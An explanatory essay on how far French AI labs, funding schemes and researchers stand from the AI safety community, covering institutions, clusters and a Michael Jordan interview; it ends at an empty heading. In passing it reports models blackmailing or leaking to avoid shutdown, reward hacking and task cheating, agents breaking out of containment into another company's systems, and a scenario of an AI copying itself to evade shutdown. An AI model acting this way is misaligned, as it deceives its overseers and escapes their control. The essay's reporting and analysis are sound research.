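# French AI research institutions and their distance from AI safety communities

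## What is the AI safety community, and what would distance from it look like?

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Over roughly the past twenty years, researchers, charities, funders, company teams and state institutes have formed a network focused on the gravest of those harms. The network operates mostly in English, and its oldest centres are Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. France has strong public and private AI laboratories, but few of their members have taken part in it. How distant they are from the network depends on what one counts, and on how one defines several terms that people in the debate use loosely.

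### The terms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple definition of the field, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. Repairing a biased hiring tool would then count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this definition appealing but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk. The AI safety *community* is narrower than the field so defined, and consists of the network of people and organisations that treat severe harm from advanced AI as their main concern. Testing what a new model can do is typical of their work. In 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete a 32-step network-attack scenario.

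Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In stress tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, some of the 16 models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid shutdown, which is a small-scale failure of alignment.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by scope (a person, a locality, the whole world) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could recover. One of Bostrom's examples of an existential risk is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. When asked to solve a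 mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Catastrophic risk is a broader term for any very large harm, including one that civilisation would survive, such as an epidemic that kills millions after someone uses AI to design the pathogen.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its standard example is the insecticide-treated bednet. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, these nets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while rich countries willingly spend over $1 million to save one of their own citizens. The same reasoning led effective altruists to AI, because they look for problems that are large and neglected. By their count, only a few thousand researchers work on alignment, while hundreds of thousands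 or more make AI systems more powerful.

Rationalism here means the community around the forum LessWrong, not the philosophy of Descartes. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky launched the forum in 2009 to teach better reasoning. Its members prize Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and a typical rationalist will estimate the probability that AI ends in disaster and argue about it in public. Rationalism and effective altruism partly overlap. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 called themselves effective altruists.

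### How the community formed

The AI safety community began with a few philosophers and amateurs and almost no money. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. In the same year, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to the dangers of AI. LessWrong followed in 2009. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, members of two charities coined the phrase "effective altruism" in 2012 while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre shared an office with Bostrom's institute. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller.

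In January 2015 AI researchers met people from this small community at a conference in Puerto Rico, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark event. Large donations soon followed. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong history compiled from 323 dated events, puts the foundation Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $81.7 million in 2021. The first big jump, in 2017, was mostly a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The worry also became more technical. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, divided it into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the task, and robustness to distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in training. Effective altruists helped to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

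*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines the AI safety community's web forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary recruit, a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. The student attends an American university, and much of that route is hard to picture at a French one.

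The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had become a major donor, collapsed in November 2022. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Other countries followed, including France, which announced INESIA in early 2025. The summit's participants also commissioned a regular scientific review. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. According to the LessWrong history's estimates, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with about $159 million from Britain's institute alone. The history's compiler acknowledges covering recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so the totals are rough, but uneven coverage is unlikely to explain such a large change.

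Some organizations in the field have also closed or changed their names. Oxford closed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. The following year Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its institute, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving. A search for the word "safety" will now miss some of the people who started AI safety work.

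### Three concerns, one chatbot

People in French debates about AI often set three concerns against one another: the harms AI already causes, its reliability as an engineering problem, and the risk of catastrophe.

The company behind a hospital chatbot may keep patients' conversations and exploit them. The chatbot may give worse answers to patients whose symptoms the training data hardly covered, and it may flatter anxious users so that they come back. These are present harms involving privacy, bias and manipulation. If a patient misspells the name of a drug and the chatbot invents a dose, an engineer would treat this as a reliability failure and would want to know how often it happens, on which inputs, and whether anyone can guarantee an upper limit. The general-purpose model underneath has also learned a great deal of biology, and someone other than a patient may ask it how to make a pathogen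 more contagious. If the hospital later allows the system to order drugs and run wards by itself, the question is whether the staff could still stop it when it pursues something they did not intend. Losing control of the system in one hospital would be an accident, but the safety community fears losing control of far more capable systems across a whole economy.

Reliability problems and catastrophic risks are more closely related than the debate suggests. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report* classes both misleading medical advice and loss of control as risks from malfunctions. Other concerns can conflict with each other. For example, storing every conversation makes a company more likely to catch someone planning a poisoning but weakens its users' privacy.

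The quarrel is mainly about attention and money, though. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a "distraction argument" that talk of unlikely future disasters draws talent and funds away from people whom AI harms today. Hürriyet Daily News' *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, an AFP story filed from Paris, reports the same complaint, with data theft and biased algorithms as the neglected problems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, tracing the safety movement's roots to eugenics and arguing that such a field will never consider anti-Black discrimination catastrophic enough to address. Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from the other side, the "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusion rarely specify what an engineer should change in a model.

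AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely confront each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half from safety research, and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and 32 papers as confrontational, though researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This suggests that most researchers in the two fields ignore each other, so a French laboratory that never mentions catastrophic risk may not be unusual.

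### Four ways to measure distance

"Distance" can refer to people, money, beliefs or research topics. Each can be checked separately, and a laboratory that is far from the safety community on one may be close on another.

One sign of distance is how rarely researchers write papers together or move between French laboratories and safety teams. Co-authorship can be measured, as Roytburg and Miller did for the fields of AI safety and AI ethics. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. If ties between French laboratories and the safety community are similarly concentrated, a few people could quickly strengthen or weaken them.

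Roytburg and Miller's count leaves out preprints, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that much new safety research appears as preprints and blog posts. The community also built its own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues. An ordinary professor will therefore look distant from the community, whether in Ohio or in Paris. The gap is specific to France only to the extent that it is larger than the gap for comparable academics elsewhere.

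One sign of distance would be a lack of French laboratories among the grantees of AI safety funders, which is easy to check. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists Coefficient Giving, CAIF, SFF and the British institute as grantmakers a newcomer might approach. None is French. But grants are a poor guide to what people study. The LessWrong history lists only $1.04 million in itemised grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, yet its count of papers on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Salaries at AI companies and universities presumably explain part of the gap, since they don't appear as grants. A French researcher on the state payroll can therefore work on the same questions without a grant from any of these funders.

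Distance in stated beliefs depends heavily on the question asked. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for a similar outcome before 2100. People who think the risk is negligible do not go to such summits, so some of the gap between 5% and 25% comes from who was surveyed.

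In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers for their single biggest worry. About 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. But O'Donovan and colleagues say that the AI Impacts survey's framing undermines the value of its findings. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take part in it because he thought many questions assumed the doomers' perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its response rate was 15%, against 4% for the other survey. The 4% is about right, since O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260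 answers. Of their respondents who gave a country, 29% were in the European Union. Neither sample is strong evidence of what French researchers think.

Researchers can also share the safety community's concerns without belonging to it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them did not know the safety community's basic concepts.

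**Research topics.** Labels are most misleading here. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, was developed as safety research, but companies now routinely use it to finish training chatbots. Using it does not make a French start-up part of the AI safety community.

The opposite mistake is to overlook safety work that goes by another name. French laboratories study robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change, and verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification. They usually call this work "trustworthy AI", the European and industrial term for AI that is reliable, explainable, robust and lawful. Robustness was on the safety community's list in 2016. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has chapters on specification,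 validation and verification alongside one on loss of control, and its subtitle includes the phrase "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem". By the simple definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine, a French team that proves a vision system will not mistake a pedestrian for a shadow is doing AI safety. Whether such a proof helps against catastrophe is less clear, because it needs a precise statement of what the system must do, and nobody knows how to write one for a general-purpose model. Such a team may share the safety community's methods but do little to address its main concern.

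## Who does AI research in France, and what is it funded to study?

France has more than 4,000 AI researchers, the third-most of any country, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. The state employs many of them and influences what the others study through its calls for projects. American companies employ a smaller group in Paris, and their laboratories trained several founders of French AI companies. The public programmes hardly ever mention alignment or loss of control, although they fund some work that the safety community would recognise as safety research.

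### The employers

Three national organisations carry out much of the public research. The CNRS covers every science from archaeology to particle physics, while Inria specialises in computer science and applied mathematics. The CEA began in 1945 as the atomic energy commission and now also develops chips and software with industry. Universities also do research, as do the grandes écoles, small and selective schools such as École polytechnique that train many of the country's engineers and have their own laboratories.

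These bodies overlap so much that it can be hard to tell which one employs a given researcher. A CNRS mathematician may share an office with a university lecturer and supervise a student paid by Inria. The Paris centre Hi! PARIS brings together five engineering schools and the business school HEC. According to Institut Polytechnique de Paris, the centre's consortium also includes Inria, the CNRS, the École des Ponts and a technical university in Troyes.

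Permanent researchers at the CNRS and Inria are civil servants. They compete for posts in annual national competitions, usually after a doctorate and some years on temporary contracts. A panel of mostly scientists reads each candidate's publications and research project, then interviews the strongest candidates and ranks them. Those hired have no teaching duties and can normally stay until they retire. For university lecturers, a national council usually has to declare candidates qualified before a university's own committee can choose among them, and the post comes with 192 hours of teaching a year. The CEA hires more like a company, on ordinary employment contracts.

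At the CNRS, committees of fellow scientists review each researcher every few years and advise on promotions. A separate national agency, Hcéres, assesses whole laboratories. Papers at the main conferences count for a lot, and so do software, doctoral students and partnerships.

Researchers in these permanent posts are fairly free to choose their topics. One at the CNRS who becomes worried about loss of control of AI can start working on it immediately. Getting hired to do such work is harder. A panel of computer scientists will recognise a good project on robustness, but may not know how to judge one on whether models deceive their overseers, particularly if the candidate has mostly published preprints and blog posts. Permanent researchers also need money for students and computers, and much of that money is tied to particular themes.

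### How the state picks themes

Most of the research themes come from the national AI strategy that France has had since 2018. In the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, the state committed a little under €1.3 billion, including €588 million for research and €366 million for defence and security. The second phase, from 2023 to 2025, had a budget of €1.06 billion, about two-thirds of it for research and higher education. President Macron announced a third phase in February 2025.

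The National Research Agency (ANR) publishes a call for the research programmes, assembles an international jury, proposes winners to the prime minister and then pays them. Inria has coordinated the research side of the strategy since 2019, so it helps steer programmes in which its own scientists take part.

The calls are often specific. ANR runs one reserved for AI, *Thématiques Spécifiques en Intelligence Artificielle (TSIA)*, whose 2025 edition was about AI for scientific discovery. In a 2026 presentation to companies, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (DGE), the public investment bank Bpifrance and Inria sorted seven of the state's AI schemes under four headings: two for embedded AI, which runs inside a device such as a car or a sensor, two for trustworthy AI, two for generative AI, and one for frugal AI, which is designed to use as little energy, computing power and data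 as its task allows. In the "Pioneers of AI" competition, whose second round had 28 winners, Bpifrance and Inria judge the technological and economic merit of projects after each stage, and only the most ambitious go on to the next, according to the French government.

These funding schemes don't forbid work on alignment. An applicant could propose a method for detecting deceptive models and might win, but would have to present it as work on trustworthy AI. Several of the schemes would also require the applicant to show that the method had a market.

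The Cour des comptes complains instead that successive short-lived calls fragment research and encourage universities to chase whatever money is on offer. It adds that the planners failed to anticipate generative AI. They consulted scientists widely when designing the second phase in 2021, but even this did not make generative AI a priority, and ChatGPT came out the following year. This suggests that such calls may be slow to pick up a new concern, although the state did then move money to generative AI within months.

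### From four institutes to nine clusters

In April 2019 an international jury chose four interdisciplinary AI institutes (the 3IA institutes): PRAIRIE in Paris, 3IA Côte d'Azur around Nice, MIAI in Grenoble and ANITI in Toulouse. Together they had 150 chairs, which are grants that let a researcher, often one who already has a permanent post, hire students and postdocs for a few years. Inria estimates that over four years the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and worked with more than 150 partners, mostly companies. PRAIRIE alone counts 79 doctoral students and 38 postdocs.

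In June 2023 the state opened a larger competition for "AI clusters", university centres that would train students as well as do research. Nine won in May 2024, including all four 3IA institutes. ANR's *IA Cluster*, an official account of the selection, puts the original budget at €500 million, while the Cour des comptes puts it at €450 million. Both report that it fell to €360 million and that the projects would last five years instead of seven.

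The jury for this competition had 16 members and two chairs. One chair was Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence company Helsing and a former head of Facebook's laboratory in Paris. The other was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known academics to warn that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Russell, a leading figure in the safety community, thus helped choose what are now the main centres of French university research in AI.

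Russell's presence seems to have made no difference to the themes. ANR lists detailed criteria under nine headings: the consortium, training, research and innovation, international reach, dissemination, strategy, governance, finance and environmental impact. None of them mentions safety, loss of control or the evaluation of dangerous models. The closest criterion concerns helping businesses and the public understand the scientific and social questions that AI raises. Juries mark applications against the criteria they receive, so Russell's presence is little evidence of his influence on the call. But it shows that personal contact with the safety community, one of the measures of distance, can exist without affecting research topics.

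Industry had more leverage, because the call required private partners to add at least 20% to the public money. Airbus, Alstom, Renault and the electricity grid operator RTE support the Toulouse cluster, which unsurprisingly works on certifying machine learning. GE Healthcare and Facebook support PRAIRIE. Companies mostly pay for research they expect to use. An aircraft manufacturer has good reason to care whether a vision system recognises a runway, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether a language model would help someone build a weapon.

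The third large programme is PEPR IA, a fundamental research programme that the CEA, the CNRS and Inria run together. According to LRI's *PEPR IA*, the government gave them only two months to design it in its mission letter of December 2022. CNRS's *Unleashing breakthrough technologies in artificial intelligence* describes the programme's aim as AI that is "more sober, safer and fairer". By mid-2025 about 150 researchers had taken part and the programme had recruited another 150 doctoral students. Its teams had produced nearly 90 conference papers, two-thirds of them for leading conferences.

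The table takes its specialities and budgets from the Cour des comptes. It adds themes that two of the clusters emphasise, taken from MIAI Cluster's site and, for ANITI, from ActuIA's *Toulouse scales up with the ANITI AI Cluster*. The chairs are those of the earlier 3IA institutes.

| Programme | Lead institution | State funding | 3IA chairs | Declared themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Université PSL, Paris | €75m | 48 | Health, society, digital humanities |
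| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | €70m | 31 | Systems, energy, industry; generative, interactive and embedded AI; human well-being and the environment |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris and HEC | €70m | – | Economics, management, engineering |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | €35m | – | Law, society and ethics; biosciences and health |
| ENACT | Universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg | €30m | – | Human–AI interaction, materials, health |
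| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | €20m | 47 | Health, observation and the environment |
| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | €20m | 24 | Aeronautics, transport; trustworthy AI |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | €20m | – | Physics, health (cancer) |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | €20m | – | Cybersecurity, environment |
| PEPR IA | CEA, CNRS and Inria | €73m over six years | – | Frugal and embedded AI; trustworthy and distributed AI; mathematical foundations |

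PostGenAI@Paris mostly has concerns other than current worries about AI, though its name sounds closer to them than any other cluster's. Science|Business' *France has committed €360 million to nine AI clusters* reports that at the cluster's launch the university's president, Nathalie Drach-Temam, called for AI that is "open, ethical and honest". The danger she stressed was misinformation. An overview on the site of Loria, a computer science laboratory in Nancy, lists the cluster's three main areas as disruptive technologies, health and resilient societies.

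### A count of the themes

The table below counts declared themes. A cluster is counted once for each theme it declares in the table above, and a research project is counted once, under the main subject of its title or stated aims. The last row covers any theme that concerns alignment, people's ability to stop AI systems, or tests of the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

The six projects described here are from PEPR IA. Slides by the mathematician Gabriel Peyré describe two of the first nine, SHARP and FOUNDRY. SHARP aims to develop systems designed to need less data and computation. FOUNDRY aims to develop a new theory of robustness to attacks, corrupted data and changing conditions that also protects fairness and privacy. The other four come from a later call for projects on the mathematics of deep learning, whose results appear in ANR's *Appel à projets* (2025). They cover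 the mathematics of generative AI, learning on geometric objects and distributions, the links between the theory and practice of deep learning, and how a generative model's error varies as its parameters change (its loss landscape).

| Theme | AI clusters (of 9) | PEPR IA projects (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 4 |
| Trustworthy AI | 1 | 1 |
| Frugality | 0 | 1 |
| Robotics | 0 | 0 |
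| Alignment, loss of control or frontier-model evaluation | 0 | 0 |

Health is the most common subject among the clusters. The five that declare it share €180 million, half of the total, although they spend some of that on other subjects. Four of the six projects are mathematical because they come from a call for mathematics, so that column is a poor guide to how the programme divides its money.

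The count for robotics is zero, but France does have robotics research. Inria has robotics software good enough that it would like to build a business on it, as it has done with its popular machine-learning library scikit-learn. The method misses this research because no cluster chose robotics as its main theme, and it could miss work on alignment in the same way. The count leaves out the subjects of the 150 chairs and includes only some of the PEPR IA projects, so a professor at PRAIRIE who publishes on deceptive models would not appear in it.

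The answer would also change under the broad definition of AI safety, which would include both FOUNDRY and ANITI. FOUNDRY's interest in changing conditions is close to "distributional shift", one of the technical problems on the safety community's 2016 list. The Cour des comptes writes that PEPR IA took up trust in order to control the "risque d'emballement", the risk of AI running away. It doesn't explain the phrase, which could mean anything from unstable software to loss of control. Still, someone who helped shape the programme, or who later described it to the auditors, seems to have been concerned about more than faulty image recognition.

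Among the 19 funding schemes (as opposed to individual projects) that the auditors list in the second phase of the strategy, one directly concerns AI safety. It is INESIA, the state's institute for evaluating AI. The scheme appears under "embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI", beside schemes for electronics and for environmental demonstrations, and it took shape after the university programmes.

The safest reading is that alignment and loss of control were not priorities for the people who designed the main French research programmes between 2018 and 2023. Some people in France may still study these topics, and without the same count for other countries, it is unclear whether France is unusual.

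### Facebook and DeepMind come to Paris

In June 2015, Facebook opened a Paris branch of FAIR, its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, which competed with the public system for its best students. Facebook had hired FAIR's founding director, the French scientist Yann LeCun, in December 2013, according to Fortune (2025). The Paris branch started with a staff of six and planned to more than double it by the end of the year, according to *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015). Its first head was Florent Perronnin, an engineer from a Paris grande école who had spent ten years at Xerox's European research centre (Technologie, 2016). Bordes was in charge by January 2018, according to Business Insider's *Facebook is planning to spend €10 million expanding its artificial intelligence centre* (2018).

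Facebook announced a cooperation agreement with Inria when it opened the laboratory (Facebook, 2015). Its main link to French public research was the CIFRE doctorate, a French scheme created in 1981 in which a company employs a doctoral student for three years and supervises the thesis jointly with an academic laboratory. In January 2018, Facebook promised €10 million over five years and said it would double the number of its scientists in Paris to 60, according to Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive*. Meyer wrote that the number of doctoral places would rise from 10 to 40, but six months later Facebook (2018) gave the starting number as 15. Facebook also paid for ten servers for French public institutions and gave money to schools from which it had hired staff.

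The best record of what became of these people is *Les trajectoires des chercheurs passés par META FAIR* (2025), by the economics consultancy Asterès. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid for the study, which presents the laboratory as good for the Paris economy. But its method is simple and easy to check. Asterès used mostly LinkedIn to look up everyone it could identify who had worked at FAIR Paris, and asked current members whether the list was complete. It found 123 people: 59 who had joined as scientists or engineers and 64 as doctoral students, of whom 42 had finished their theses.

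Of the students who had finished, 62% now worked outside Meta, compared with 15% of the scientists and engineers. Hardly anyone left France. Of the 32 people who had left Meta and were still in the country, nine were at Mistral AI, the Paris company that develops language models, and six were at Google DeepMind's Paris office. Three had gone to Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, and three to public research. Two of Mistral's three founders had been doctoral students and then researchers at FAIR Paris, as had its first employee. Three of Kyutai's six founders also came from FAIR Paris.

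Asterès did not set out to count safety researchers, but its figures leave almost no chance that any of the leavers in France joined a French non-profit devoted to AI safety. It puts 10% of them in private non-profit research, or about three people, and three were at Kyutai. Some leavers could still do safety work within a company, and one former student spent time at OpenAI before founding a start-up for AI voices. On the whole, the people FAIR Paris trained to build models went on to do so.

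Asterès lists among FAIR's releases the first Llama language model, the image-recognition model DINOv2 and FAISS, a library for finding similar items in very large collections. People downloaded DINOv2 more than nine million times in roughly a month in early 2025. FAIR published papers and released code much as a university would, which made it an attractive partner for public laboratories. It also gave a generation of French students an idea of what an excellent AI laboratory does, and studying catastrophic risk was not an obvious part of that work.

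Google expanded in Paris in 2018 with two teams. Bousquet (2018), in *Investing in France's AI Ecosystem*, described a Google research group that had a partnership with Inria and planned to offer CIFRE doctorates. Cordelia Schmid, a leading computer vision researcher, divided her time between the group and Inria. The other team belonged to DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014. SiliconANGLE's *Google's DeepMind opens new AI lab in Paris* (2018) reported that Rémi Munos, a French researcher already at DeepMind, would lead the laboratory, and that it would work mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The head of the CNRS welcomed the laboratory as a source of new collaborations.

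DeepMind had an alignment team in London, and a similar team in Paris would have been the most natural link between French researchers and the safety community. The launch plans for the Paris lab did not include one. Munos spoke of contributing to research, teaching students and joining a network of French laboratories. In SiliconANGLE's report, only the writer hinted at danger, calling a single AI able to do everything an "exciting and terrifying possibility". Launch plans are weak evidence about the following eight years, and reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, so individual researchers in Paris may well have worked on problems that their London colleagues would call safety. But a French student would have noticed this work only if it had a team with its own leader, posts and doctoral students.

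Both companies still matter in Paris, though FAIR has become less like a university. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its Superintelligence Labs in October 2025, and RTÉ reported that the cuts affected FAIR. In August 2026 the laboratory was still hiring in Paris. Meta's *Research Scientist, FAIR SGT* (2026) advertised a job working on language models that learn from less data or keep learning over time, for "both product and frontier model efforts". In November Meta's French subsidiary was completing a plan for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave by agreement, according to La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026). That figure covers the whole subsidiary, so it is unclear how many people will leave FAIR. Asterès found six former FAIR members at DeepMind, which shows that its Paris office was active and recruiting from FAIR by the spring of 2025.

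### Starting out in alignment

For a master's student in Paris who wants a career in alignment, the main obstacle is finding a supervisor who has a grant, wants to work on the subject and can describe it in words that fit the grant. Money for a doctorate is less of a problem, because the clusters, PEPR IA and the universities all pay for doctorates, and the clusters plan to increase their yearly number of doctoral students from 2,200 to 3,600 by 2030. A thesis on the robustness of language models, or on the mathematics of how they learn, would fit existing programmes fairly easily. A CIFRE doctorate requires a company interested in the results, and a company that builds chatbots might want to know why they ignore instructions.

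Computing power is less of a barrier than one might expect, because researchers who publish their results can usually use Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, at little or no cost. Its capacity more than tripled in the second phase of the strategy and is enough for many experiments on open-weight models, but demand is more than five times what the machine can supply.

AI researchers in France face uncertain job prospects after the doctorate. The Cour des comptes finds that cluster money mostly pays for temporary contracts, with no guarantee that the posts will last. A €40 million scheme was meant to fund chairs if universities created permanent posts, but by mid-2025 the state had committed none of the money and had postponed the scheme to the third phase. Private companies also offer salaries that universities struggle to match. These problems affect every young AI researcher in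 France, but they are worse for those whose subject has few senior people to write references, sit on recruitment panels or create new posts. Those researchers have fewer places to apply than a researcher in medical imaging, who can try four other cities after being turned down in one.

A student who does win a permanent CNRS or Inria post has a salary for life that does not depend on a donor or a company, and most safety researchers in London or San Francisco have no such security. A handful of these researchers could train students, join the panels and make AI safety an ordinary research subject.

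## What do scientists in French public laboratories say about catastrophic risk?

Scientists in French public laboratories disagree publicly about catastrophic risk. Several call talk of superintelligence science fiction or marketing, while a few have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. A permanent post at the CNRS or Inria leaves scientists free to speak as well as to choose their topics, but they don't speak for their employers, and the CNRS has people on both sides. An American made the fullest version of the sceptical case in October 2026.

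### Michael Jordan in *Libération*

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, now works full-time at Inria in Paris, where he heads a chair on "markets and learning". Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, interviewed him for the newspaper *Libération* after a summer in which OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, warning of a threat to humanity's existence. Jordan found the summer "totally frustrating".

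Jordan's first complaint is that "superintelligence" is a term from science fiction. He says talking about it is harmless until it becomes the main thing people say about AI, and that it then harms technology, young people and the outlook of whole countries. He has argued along these lines since 2019, when he published two articles objecting to the term "artificial intelligence" itself, which he thought was bound to cause hysteria.

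One can accept all of this and still worry about losing control of AI. The agents that got into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, but OpenAI still failed to contain them. Whether a more capable system is called superintelligent makes little difference to whether people could stop it.

Cerf asked whether the breach was "fear marketing" or a sign of something new in the models. Jordan answered that it was both, but above all bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get. OpenAI, he said, had run "rather stupid experiments", letting the agents act freely and encouraging them.

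Many people who fear extinction accept half of this. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, signed an open letter on the incidents in October 2026. According to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), an AFP report, the signatories wrote that the breaches could be seen as an irresponsible lapse from standard security practice. They want companies to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet, but they also ask for better alignment. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, puts more of the blame on the models. Its *AISN #78* points out that AI systems have long cheated to complete tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol seems especially prone to it. The center also expects robust containment to take years, while AI capabilities improve much faster than computer security.

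The comparison with chemistry fails here. A cracked vessel can fully explain a chemical leak, because chemicals don't search for cracks. Poor containment explains how OpenAI's agents could get out, but not why they then broke into another company's systems. Jordan's answer is that the experimenters encouraged them. How much the incident shows about alignment therefore depends on exactly what OpenAI had told the agents to do.

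Jordan also finds none of the steps in Hinton's route to superintelligence credible. As Jordan summarises it, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain functions and can reproduce it in silicon. In this account, we could then make as many copies as we liked and pool what they learned, which would produce something like exponential growth and eventually superintelligence.

His first point is well supported, since nobody has worked out how the brain functions. But copying and pooling are ordinary practice. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes a copy of it, and companies train large models by running many copies on different data and combining the results. It is much more doubtful that this leads to exponential growth.

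Loss of control doesn't require that jump, or a copied brain. SciTechDaily summarises a warning from leading AI scientists that a system with undesirable goals could gain people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers around the world to avoid being switched off. The separate steps are plausible, since confidence tricksters and computer worms already do most of these things. But the warning depends on the assumption that a system could acquire such goals and pursue them unnoticed for a long time, and a sceptic would do better to challenge that assumption than the theory of the brain.

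Jordan is harshest about calls to slow down. "It's theater", he says. He thinks the companies know they will keep going, and that they ask for regulation while hoping to control it. Once they are on the stock market, he adds, they will also be able to excuse a missed quarterly target by saying they were busy saving humanity. He says the young employees who resign in protest claim to give up money but already have their stock options.

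Some of the evidence supports Jordan. AFP reports that the large American technology companies signed a non-binding code of conduct at the White House in September 2026, in place of regulation that the Trump administration wanted to avoid. But Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A government could use such tools against the companies, so this would be an odd request to make purely for show. However, the employees asked for the tools only in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, which commits them to little. In any case, Jordan's charge is about motives, and a company can give a true warning for a bad reason. University scientists with no shareholders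 to placate have given the same warning.

Jordan makes an exception for Bengio, who, in Jordan's words, "takes action" and works directly on safety. So Jordan doesn't seem to object to safety research itself.

He held these views at Berkeley, years before this interview, so they are not a product of French research. But French institutions do give him a platform. In February 2025 he opened a conference organised by Hi! PARIS, where, according to HEC Paris, he dismissed the plans of Sam Altman and Elon Musk as "nonsense" and warned that the race to build the biggest language model "is going to ruin us".

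### Other voices in Paris

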